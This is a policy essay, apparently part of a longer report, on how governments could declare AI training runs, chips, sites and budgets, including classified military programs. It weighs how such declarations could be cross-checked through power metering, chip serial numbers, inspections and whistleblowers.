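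The UN's report on military expenditures is broader and much less detailed. Since the early 1980s, the General Assembly has invited every member to report its military spending each year, by categories such as personnel, procurement, and research and development. Participation peaked at 81 states in 2002 and has been well below that in recent years. The research and development figure could include an AI program without changing noticeably, and the form has no field for contractors.

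Outside estimates show how much an official total can omit. China's defense budget for 2024 was about $230 billion, but the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put its military spending at $314 billion. Part of the difference is spending that the official defense budget excludes, including money for the paramilitary police and some military research. Governments define military spending differently, so these omissions need not be secret or dishonest. An AI declaration would therefore need a single definition of AI spending.

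Intelligence agencies publish the least about their budgets. Since 2007 US law has required the government to disclose the total budget of its national intelligence program after each fiscal year, and the Pentagon has released a separate figure for military intelligence. Together they came to $106.3 billion in fiscal 2024. The government gives no breakdown by agency or purpose. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked the detailed request for that year, which matched the published request of $52.6 billion. This is evidence that the published total was accurate, but the public learned how the money was divided between the CIA and the other agencies only through the leak.

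A state could publish a similar single figure for all AI computing paid for by its defense and intelligence agencies. The figure would not reveal any individual project, but a sudden jump would give other governments a reason to ask questions. It would be much more useful than a total that also covered salaries and satellites.

### What a classified budget could absorb

Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings and utilities for $12 billion. A 100 MW site would cost about $3.8 billion. The estimate applies the same rate to all hardware and locations, so it is only a rough guide for China, where chips and construction may have different prices. It also covers the capital needed to get a site running, which the owner may borrow and repay over many years.

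| Published or estimated figure | Amount | Cost of a 100 MW site as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Senate's draft Genesis ceiling, fiscal 2027 | $0.47 billion | About 810% |
| US intelligence, fiscal 2024 | $106 billion | 3.6% |
| US national defense, fiscal 2024 | About $886 billion | 0.4% |
| Gap between China's official and estimated military spending, 2024 | About $84 billion | 4.5% |

The site would cost more than the published Genesis budget line, but its cost could easily go unnoticed in US intelligence or defense spending. Published US intelligence spending rose by $6.7 billion between fiscal 2023 and 2024, enough to pay for the site with almost $3 billion left over. Spread evenly over five years, the site would cost $760 million a year, less than 1% of total intelligence spending.

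In the mid-1990s, investigators found that the National Reconnaissance Office, an American intelligence agency, had by accident or habit built up almost $4 billion in unspent money without Congress realizing how large the balance was. The agency had also built a new headquarters in Virginia, visible from the road, for more than $300 million, and senators on the intelligence committee complained that they had not known the full cost. If legislators with security clearances could miss sums of this size, foreign governments have little chance of detecting them from a published total.

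Smaller countries have less room to hide this spending in existing budgets. Britain's intelligence agencies share a published budget of around £4 billion a year, and a 100 MW site would cost roughly £3 billion. The agencies could not pay for one in a single year without a visible increase in their budget, although the much larger defense budget might be able to absorb the cost.

Even the United States would find it harder to hide spending on the largest sites. At Epoch AI's rate, a 946 MW site like Colossus 2 would cost about $36 billion, a third of the total US intelligence budget. Chessen and Martell estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US economic output a year, or $100 billion today, enough for 2.6 gigawatts of AI data centers. The government hid the Manhattan Project's spending from most of Congress, but it had an enormous wartime budget to hide it in.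 In peacetime, a secret program on that scale would take nearly all of the intelligence budget, or more than a tenth of the defense budget. Published totals could therefore give some warning of a program as large as the biggest commercial ones.

Published budgets would reveal almost nothing about a modest program in rented buildings. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 40 MW, and building a site for it would cost a government roughly $1.5 billion. Renting the 29,000 chips for about 70 million chip-hours would cost $174 million at $2.50 per chip-hour. That is less than 0.2% of American intelligence spending, and the government could pay it through a contractor as an ordinary cloud-computing bill.

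## Military and classified work

If its declarations can leave out military and classified work, a government could publish every other run, site, chip total and budget described so far, accurately and on time, and still build frontier AI in secret. Suppose the defense ministry and intelligence agencies of the invented country use 30,000 of the 80,000 H100-equivalents that its government owns or rents. The government would declare only the other 50,000. Inspectors could confirm that this civilian list was accurate and complete while the undeclared chips completed a training run of 10^26 FLOP in less than 100 days.

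A broad clause may be easier to agree on now than later. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this might change as governments recognized the geopolitical stakes. A government without a secret site has nothing to disclose when it makes the pledge, but its officials will want an exemption once it has such a site.

### The European Union's exemption

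The EU AI Act contains such an exemption. Article 2(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU, exempts AI systems supplied, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The preamble justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and that international law is a more appropriate framework for military AI.

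The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A company that sells the same system to hospitals and armies has to comply with the Act, and a police force that borrows a military system has to make sure the system complies. But the army's own use of either system stays exempt. A commentary on the legal site Verfassungsblog also points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which the Act does cover. A counterterrorism unit, for example, could plausibly claim to serve either.

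The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but did not change the article's defense exemption.

If a defense ministry trained a model in secret, the Act's research and development exemption would cover the model until it went into service, and the defense exemption would cover it once the armed forces started using it. These exemptions are defensible in a law that mainly regulates products, but the same wording in a declaration would be easy to abuse. A general-purpose model has no exclusive purpose during training, so a ministry could call the training run military until it ended and then decide who would get the model.

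### The arms-control "dead zone"

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is also deeply integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. A state can pass off military work on such a technology as civilian, and because the technology is so deeply integrated, inspectors who look closely enough to tell the difference will learn many other secrets. Their chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

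Vaynman and Volpe argue that nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it occupies a narrow niche with its own facilities. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the host's conventional forces. To check a limit on a large AI model, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how the state uses it, which could expose both military weaknesses and trade secrets. They therefore consider an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed for such models.

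They expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognize too. A crewless warship needs no living quarters, so a navy could put missile launchers on an autonomous cargo ship that looks like any other cargo ship.

Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately making military AI recognizable. Armed forces could run it on distinctive hardware and isolated networks, and add digital watermarks that identify it as military. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set these standards, audit military systems and share advanced military AI only with countries that complied. Vaynman and Volpe cite rockets as a precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting the missiles in remote underground silos and launching the space rockets from above ground, so observers could easily tell them apart.

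The precedent is weaker than it looks, because the superpowers built silos to protect their missiles from attack, and the visible difference was a side effect. Militaries often have reason to use the same AI as civilians, since companies build the best models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) mentions Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Watermarks also would not identify secret systems, because the owners of those systems would not apply them.

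Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that states will be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel is possible only if no member can keep a secret lead for long or gain much from it, and if being first to AGI does not let a state eliminate its rivals. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could give one country such a decisive advantage, but warn that its rivals may fear this anyway. Governments that believe a secret program could bring a decisive advantage will be reluctant to join a cartel, and just as reluctant to fill in a declaration honestly.

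### Declaring size without revealing use

The dead-zone argument is about limits on what states do with AI. To check such a limit, inspectors have to know what a system is for. The pledge sets no limits, and it can cover every large run and every large group of chips regardless of purpose. The entry "Building 4 has 30,000 H100-equivalents" is useful even to a reader who doesn't know whether the chips are used to plan supply routes or analyze satellite images. The similarity between military and civilian AI is a problem for the declaration only if the scope clause exempts one of them, because a government could then hide a program by relabeling it.

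A United Nations paper on verification makes a similar distinction, listing the size of computing resources and a model's uses as separate claims that a party might verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) goes further, suggesting limits on the computing power used for military AI on the grounds that it can be measured and verified. The proposal relies partly on an untested hypothesis that computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military applications than in AI generally. That may be wrong, since the software that picks targets for a drone can be small. The pledge does not depend on this hypothesis because it covers only frontier systems.

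A state could declare its classified computing power while giving up little secrecy, but the integration of AI into military work would make the declaration much harder to verify. The declaration would reveal the size of the program, and a rival would see from a jump from 30,000 military chips to 300,000 that priorities had changed. To confirm that the chips in a given military building had not carried out an undeclared run, inspectors would need records of what the military had been computing, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse that kind of access.

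A state can reduce this problem a little by choosing where to put its AI data centers. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting them on sensitive military sites, where inspectors might learn other secrets. The Special Competitive Studies Project has proposed a computing cluster on a military base, which would go against this advice.

### Four ways to write the clause

The simplest approach is to exclude military work openly:

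"The government will declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP except those carried out for military or national security purposes."

Exempting military and classified work would create a loophole that could grow to cover civilian work, because the government alone would decide what counted as national security. Other states might also distrust the rest of the list. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered Go. They treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Still, stating the exclusion openly is better than leaving it unsaid, because other states would then know that the list is incomplete.

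The government could instead acknowledge its classified work and publish the total computing power, much as the United States publishes total intelligence spending:

"On 31 December 2027, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and their contractors owned or rented 30,000 H100-equivalents for AI work."

If the government declared only the chips its agencies held on a set date, an agency could rent another 100,000 in January, train a model and return them by summer without the declaration showing it. To prevent this, the government could declare the highest number of chips held at any point in the year and the total chip-hours used. If 30,000 chips ran all year, they would use about 263 million chip-hours. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 70 million, so readers would know that the agencies had enough capacity for three such runs, though not whether they had carried out any. If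 the government declared a range instead of an exact number of chips, the range would have to be narrow. An agency that had 20,000 chips and declared "20,000 to 50,000" could add 30,000 more, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 100 days, without changing its entry.

A third approach is to declare the details in confidence:

"Each January the government will tell the governments listed in Annex A the location, total number of chips and large training runs of every classified AI site."

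The declaration's value depends on which states Annex A names to receive it. If the annex names only allies, the rivals who most need reassurance will learn nothing. Including rivals would give them a list of targets, and the public still couldn't tell a detailed declaration from a nearly empty one. The government should at least publish the annex and the date of each exchange, so that outsiders notice if the exchanges stop.

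Confidentiality also makes the promise easier to break. Patell and Guest explain that a public commitment is more credible because audiences at home and abroad can hold the government to it, although they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. If the declaration were confidential, hardly anyone else would know that the government had broken its promise.

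Domestic law might also prevent a state from declaring some projects. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Atomic Energy Act restricts nuclear information even if it comes from private research, and bars its exchange with other countries unless the law specifically authorizes it. If Congress treated AI research the same way, a company's project could become secret even without government funding, and officials would need legal authorization to declare it to other countries.

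The last approach is a promise about places:

"No public body, or anyone acting for one, will carry out a training run above 10^26 FLOP except at a site on the published list."

This promise covers the military without requiring it to explain its work, and a single leaked record of a large run at an unlisted site would prove it false. But an intelligence agency could secretly train a frontier model at a listed site. If it used building 2 at Harrow Flats after the science ministry's run ended, the promise would still be literally true.

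The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts the chips as well, so an unmonitored cluster above its limit of 16 H100-equivalents is a violation even if nobody uses it. A voluntary pledge could also restrict chips, but with a higher limit, because armed forces need some on ships and in command posts. Without inspectors, other states would have to look for violations themselves. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation.

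The promise about places is the best starting point, as long as the government also gives notice of every large run at a listed site, whoever orders it. The government could then list a military run's purpose in the register as "classified" while still giving the run's site, dates and size. It could also publish the total amount of classified computing and share more sensitive details with other governments in confidence.

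Someone in the government also has to know about all the programs. The Pentagon discloses its most secret ones, known as "waived" special access programs, to only a few senior members of Congress. Patell and Guest suggest ending this status for programs derived from AI. At a minimum, the office that prepares the declaration would need an official with access to all of them.

### Who sees what, and when

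States could go much further than any of these clauses. The AI Futures Project has compared four arrangements for a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. The table includes its guesses about how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Who would see what | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public sees nearly all algorithms, code, experiments and training runs, but not the models themselves | About 67% |
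| Filtered transparency | American and Chinese auditors work inside secure data centers and release redacted reports | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on site and cannot send information out | About 14% |
| No large-scale AI research | Governments exchange declarations of computing power and allow physical inspections | None, because there would be no new algorithms |

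The authors call these estimates very rough and say they are not security experts. They recommend total research transparency because they worry more about poor regulation than about the help leaked algorithms would give secret projects. That judgment depends partly on how dangerous secret projects are, and in *Additional Research for Plan A* the group admits that it is substantially uncertain about how it modeled them.

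A declaration of runs, sites, chips and budgets would contain no algorithms, so these percentages do not apply to it. They do suggest keeping technical details out of it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that some valuable insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, would have the finished model.

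The table below is one possible way to assign access to each part of the declaration. The times are the longest delays allowed.

| Item | Public | Shared between governments | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Civilian runs: notice before the start. Classified runs: size band and dates, six months after the end | Notice before every run, with site and size; final figures 30 days after the end | Purpose of classified runs |
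| Sites | Location, power and whether the government uses the site, from the start of construction | Tenants and classified users, every quarter | Security arrangements |
| Chips | National and classified totals, three months after each quarter | Totals by site and chip model, one month after each quarter | Serial numbers, unless there are inspections |
| Agencies | Each ministry or agency that trains large models, within 30 days of a change | Classified units and their contractors, within 30 days of a change | Names of staff |
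| Budgets | Civilian programs in full and one total for classified AI computing, six months after the fiscal year | Payments to the main classified contractors, at the same time | Individual classified projects |
| Models | Dates of safety tests on civilian models and the tester's name, within 30 days | The same for classified models | Weights, code, training data and methods, indefinitely |

Publication delays matter least for budgets and most for training runs, which other governments need to hear about in advance even if the public has to wait. Delays also matter for chip totals, because if a military's holdings grew 2.5-fold a year, a six-month-old figure would be only about 63% of the current total. The declaration should set the release date of each delayed item in advance, because officials who can extend a delay whenever they like may never publish.

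## Checking the parts against one another

A government that leaves 100,000 chips out of its declaration also has to explain the building that houses them, the electricity they use and the money they cost. The sites' IT power limits how many chips can run, their number limits how much training they can do in a given time, and the budget limits what the government could have built, bought or rented. So a false entry will often contradict others unless the government falsifies those as well.

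### 600 MW and 300,000 chips

Suppose a government owns all the data centers in its frontier AI program and declares these invented figures:

| Item | Declared |
|---|---|
| IT power at all sites | 600 MW |
| AI chips | 300,000 H100s |
| Large training runs in the last 90 days | One, of 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Cost of the sites and their equipment | $18.5 billion |

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Networking, storage and other IT overheads bring this to about 1.45 kW. At that rate, the sites have enough power for many more chips than the government declared:

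600,000 kW / 1.45 kW per chip ≈ 413,800 chips

By the formula used for the training register, the extra 113,800 chips could perform about 6.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 35% utilization, which is more than the declared run.

The government may have a good explanation. Its site entries give the largest load the buildings can support, so more than a quarter of the racks may still be empty. Ordinary servers may also use some of the power.

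The declared budget of $18.5 billion does not rule out more than 300,000 chips. At Epoch AI's rates, the land, buildings and utilities for 600 MW would cost $7.2 billion, and the servers and networking for 300,000 chips would cost $11.3 billion, which together match the budget. Filling the buildings with chips would raise the total to $22.8 billion, but a government that got a 19% discount on everything could have filled them for $18.5 billion.

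Satellite images would not expose the extra chips either. Suppose outside analysts also estimate 600 MW from the cooling equipment. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, the true capacity could plausibly be as low as 429 MW. Sites of that size could hold only about 295,600 H100s, slightly fewer than the government declared. If other governments asked about the gap, the declaring government could say it had overstated its power and change the entry to 435 MW, and analysts could not disprove this from the images.

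### Serial numbers and meter readings

If inspectors could visit these sites, a list of serial numbers would settle how many chips are there. If there were 413,800, the list would omit 27% of them, and inspectors who picked ten chips at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one not on the list. Without a visit, other governments could ask chip makers for the serial numbers of chips sold to the country and look for any missing from the declaration.

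Metered power could also be checked against the declaration. The declared chips and their overheads can draw at most about 435 MW, so a reading of 500 MW would refute the declaration unless the government could point to other equipment. A reading of 350 MW would be consistent with the declaration, since busy H100 servers draw about 80% of their rated power, but it wouldn't rule out extra chips that were idle that day or newer models. By Parshall's calculation, one of Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers needs about 0.66 kW per H100-equivalent, roughly half as much as an H100 server, so the same reading could represent almost twice the declared computing capacity.

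A serial number identifies both the chip and its model, so it is the better choice if the government will add only one field.

### Hidden chips and hidden runs

To hide the extra 113,800 chips, the government might have to falsify several entries, and other people hold records that could contradict each of them.

| Entry | Who else has a record |
|---|---|
| Chip total | Chip makers, exporting countries' customs offices |
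| Site power and chips on site | Electricity company, satellite analysts |
| Budget | Auditors, contractors, lenders |
| Training runs | Data-center operators and their staff |

Records held abroad are the most valuable for checking a state's declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) warns that governments may be able to get companies in their jurisdiction to falsify records. If a ministry's chip total agrees with a domestic operator's, the same official may have dictated both figures. Agreement with a foreign manufacturer's sales records is much stronger evidence, but other governments would have no such records for Chinese-made chips.

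These cross-checks are much weaker against a secret run on declared chips. The 300,000 chips in the example could perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, three times as much as the declared run. The government could use the remainder to train a second frontier model and report that training as small experiments. It would have to falsify only its account of what the chips did, because its entries for sites, chips and spending would be true.

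One remedy is to have someone else confirm the notice of each training run. A United Nations brief describes a system in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model, and data-center companies would check the notice before providing the computing power. This suits developers who rent their chips, but a government that owned its data centers would be checking its own notice.

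Power meters might eventually provide an independent check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how much secret computation an operator could fit under a trusted meter reading. The energy used per operation depends on how the operator runs the chips, so the same reading can correspond to very different amounts of work. In the worst case, based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Additional checks, such as re-running the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the figure to 0.059.

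Even that might not be enough for the pledge. If the fraction were also 5.9% for H100s, then for 300,000 of them running at top speed for 90 days it would come to about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly three times the reporting threshold.

The same researchers had more success recognizing the type of work a data center was doing. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging data about once a second, which makes the data center's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports a method that caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. When the operator used the best disguise the researchers tried, the method still caught at least 87% of runs within a day. In small-scale tests, training an equally good model under this disguise also took about two to four times as much computing power.

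These results provide false-alarm rates for detecting training this way, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) complained nobody had published. But the power data were simulated, and the method detects the rhythm, not training itself. It would probably miss long stretches of reinforcement learning, which look much like serving customers.

### What more access would allow

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ways of checking on another country by the access they need. Some need little or none, some need the other government's permission, and some need special rules for the hardware. The table below applies roughly the same division to a declaration.

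| Method | Access | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, intelligence | None | Large sites, construction | In use |
| Inspections | Voluntary visits | Chips at declared sites | Feasible now |
| Chip registry | Owners' reports, spot checks | Chip total | Less than a year |
| Whistleblowers, interviews | Contact with staff | Any entry | Ready, but effectiveness unclear |
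| Location checks built into chips | Secure chips | Where chips are | At least two years, as of late 2024 |
| Power meters | Devices at the data center | Amount and type of computing | Measurements on A100s, simulations |
| Network monitors, re-running samples | Devices inside the data center, a trusted computer | Individual training runs | Designs, with key parts unbuilt |

Without access, other governments can see the rough size of a program. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that states without access can follow one another's investments in computing and power infrastructure but cannot reliably learn what the chips are doing.

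Voluntary visits would add a great deal for little technical effort. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The obstacle is political, since the host has to let them in. In the example, a visit could settle whether the sites held 300,000 chips or 413,800, but counting chips would not show whether there had been a second run.

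To check the runs themselves, governments would need technical equipment in the data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds: security features in the chips, monitors on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Together with whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, these would give six largely independent ways to catch a violation. According to the paper, however, states could probably get around the technical methods until substantial further research is done.

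Estimates of how long it will take to develop verification differ widely. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. For verification built into AI hardware, the experts cited in the United Nations brief gave estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". In 2026 IFP still described the field as in its infancy, with barely 50 people working on it by some optimistic counts.

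### Matching released models to runs

Other governments could check parts of a state's declaration without entering a building. *AI Model Registries* (2024) recommends that developers register models before releasing them to the public. If each registration also had to include the number of the run that produced the model, a released model with no matching run in the declaration would show that the state had left one out. When a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of training data, analysts could also estimate the total FLOP used to train it and notice if the declared figure was too low.

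Every model would need its own run number. *AI Model Registries* considers letting developers register similar models as one family, but points out that models in the same family can differ by many orders of magnitude in size and training compute. A large undeclared run could easily go unnoticed in such a family.

The obvious weakness is that a secret program need not release anything. Baker and colleagues make this point about all checks on public AI products. Cankaya's working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, includes among its possible treaty rules a requirement that developers get approval before using a model, even internally. That would bring unreleased models into the match, but inspectors could enforce it only in data centers they already knew about. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie and colleagues, 2025) suggests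 that secure hardware could produce receipts linking a model in use to its verified training, but this approach has the same limitation.

### How small a site can be found

Visits to declared sites cannot show that the list of sites is complete. Baker and colleagues warn that a state intent on cheating will exploit the weakest part of a verification system. Once inspectors can monitor declared data centers well, the weakest part will probably be the search for undeclared ones.

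*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how this search gets harder as sites shrink. The last column of the table uses the chip speed assumed in the first training example.

| H100-equivalents at the site | What an outsider could see | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large power and cooling load | 29 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 290 days |
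| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years |

Sites that nobody is trying to hide can mostly be found down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW. An experimental image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite recognized all the data centers above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records also become less useful below that size. An earlier study estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, but between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

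Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a state actively conceals its sites, others cannot rule out a hidden one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. This range matters most for the pledge because a single such site could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in one to ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure is based on one analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

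Chip records give another upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. That bound is very loose, since a million H100s could finish the run in three days. It would be tighter if governments tracked new chips from the factory, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable than searching for secret data centers. They think a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

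Electricity companies might find much smaller sites. With cooling, 16 H100s draw about 26 kW around the clock, as much as 20 American households. Illegal cannabis farms in British Columbia each used a similar amount, which Parshall estimates at 20 to 40 kW, and together they were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility compared the power flowing through its lines with the readings on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

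Parshall also calculates how many inspections it would take to catch a run of 10^26 FLOP spread over about 130 of these clusters, each sharing a meter with a larger electricity user. About 235,000 sites in the United States are large enough to be candidates. Inspectors could visit fewer than 3,000 of them a year at random and have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years, assuming they always recognized a cluster when they visited its site. The US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

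This would be a practical way for a government to check its own companies before declaring their chips and runs. It would do little to reassure other governments about that government's own program, because the calculation relies on grid data that a state could withhold or alter.

How good detection has to be depends on what a cheater stands to gain. By a standard argument that Parshall cites, a rational state cheats only if

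probability of getting caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a state's gain from a secret model is nine times the penalty, deterring it requires a 90% chance of detection. A voluntary pledge carries no formal penalty, so a government that expected a decisive advantage from secrecy might accept almost any risk of exposure.

### People who know

Spreading a program over many sites makes each site harder to detect but means more people know about the program. Parshall estimates that the 130 clusters would need one or two full-time technicians for repairs alone. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice the equipment.

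Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, though how well they would work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A detailed declaration would make whistleblowing easier. If it listed the state's data centers, an engineer at an unlisted one would know the list was incomplete, even without knowing what the model was for or who had ordered it. A promise of "transparency" alone would give the same engineer nothing definite to report.

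Protecting an employee who reports a government's own secret program is harder, because that government also controls the police and the courts. In its pledge, the state could name an international office that employees may contact and promise not to prosecute anyone who reports an undeclared site to that office. A government running a secret program might break this promise too, but doing so could draw attention it is trying to avoid.

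### Proposals for a verifiable data center

In 2026 IFP proposed that the US government and AI companies form a consortium to develop verification technology. No organization currently has a mandate to get this technology ready for use. The consortium would coordinate a pilot data center where outsiders could verify what the chips were doing. Before that, it would give researchers access to test hardware. Lack of access is a major obstacle because a single rack of the latest equipment can cost over $3 million. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams with small clusters made mock agreements and won prizes for cheating undetected or catching other teams cheating. IFP also wants DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund prototypes, as it did for the detection of Soviet nuclear tests in the 1960s.

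Cankaya's working paper gives one of the more detailed designs for the technology inside such a building. Network monitors would record the data passing between chips and give the inspecting side only a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprints reveal nothing about the contents, but they let inspectors detect any later change to a record. Inspectors would then choose records at random, and the operator would have to load them into an isolated computer that re-ran the work and reported only whether it matched the declaration. Cankaya wants the system to fit existing data centers, be installable within weeks or months, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors.

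Cankaya expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, would not be enough to stop covert development. This is a serious objection to relying on a declaration, because declarations consist mostly of totals. It is less serious for the pledge than for a treaty banning certain uses of AI, since the pledge only requires large runs to be visible. A fingerprint might also fail to match because of an honest mistake, such as a software fault, so the two sides would need an agreed procedure for telling mistakes from cheating before either made an accusation. The governments in the earlier example would need a similar procedure for the 113,800 missing chips.

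Progress so far has been on paper and in small experiments. Cankaya describes the design as a working draft. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a related proposal, the Glass Perimeter, which is also in early development, although its remaining problems seem to be mostly engineering. IFP notes that most of the promising technologies are not yet working prototypes.

A verifiable data center would also do nothing to reveal an undeclared one. IFP therefore wants US intelligence agencies to monitor foreign computing power as well, by combining human sources, intercepted communications, satellite and infrared images, and records of the chip supply chain. If governments wanted an agreement before the verification technology was ready, they would probably have to rely heavily on this monitoring. Aarne and Petrie suggest that agencies could also watch for changes in AI researchers' behavior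 that might indicate they have joined a secret project.

National monitoring doesn't need the suspected country's permission, but Baker and colleagues point out that third parties would find its results hard to verify. An agency that discovered an undeclared data center might be unwilling to reveal how, and the accused government could deny it. Agencies also rarely publish their methods, so outsiders cannot tell how far this monitoring has advanced.
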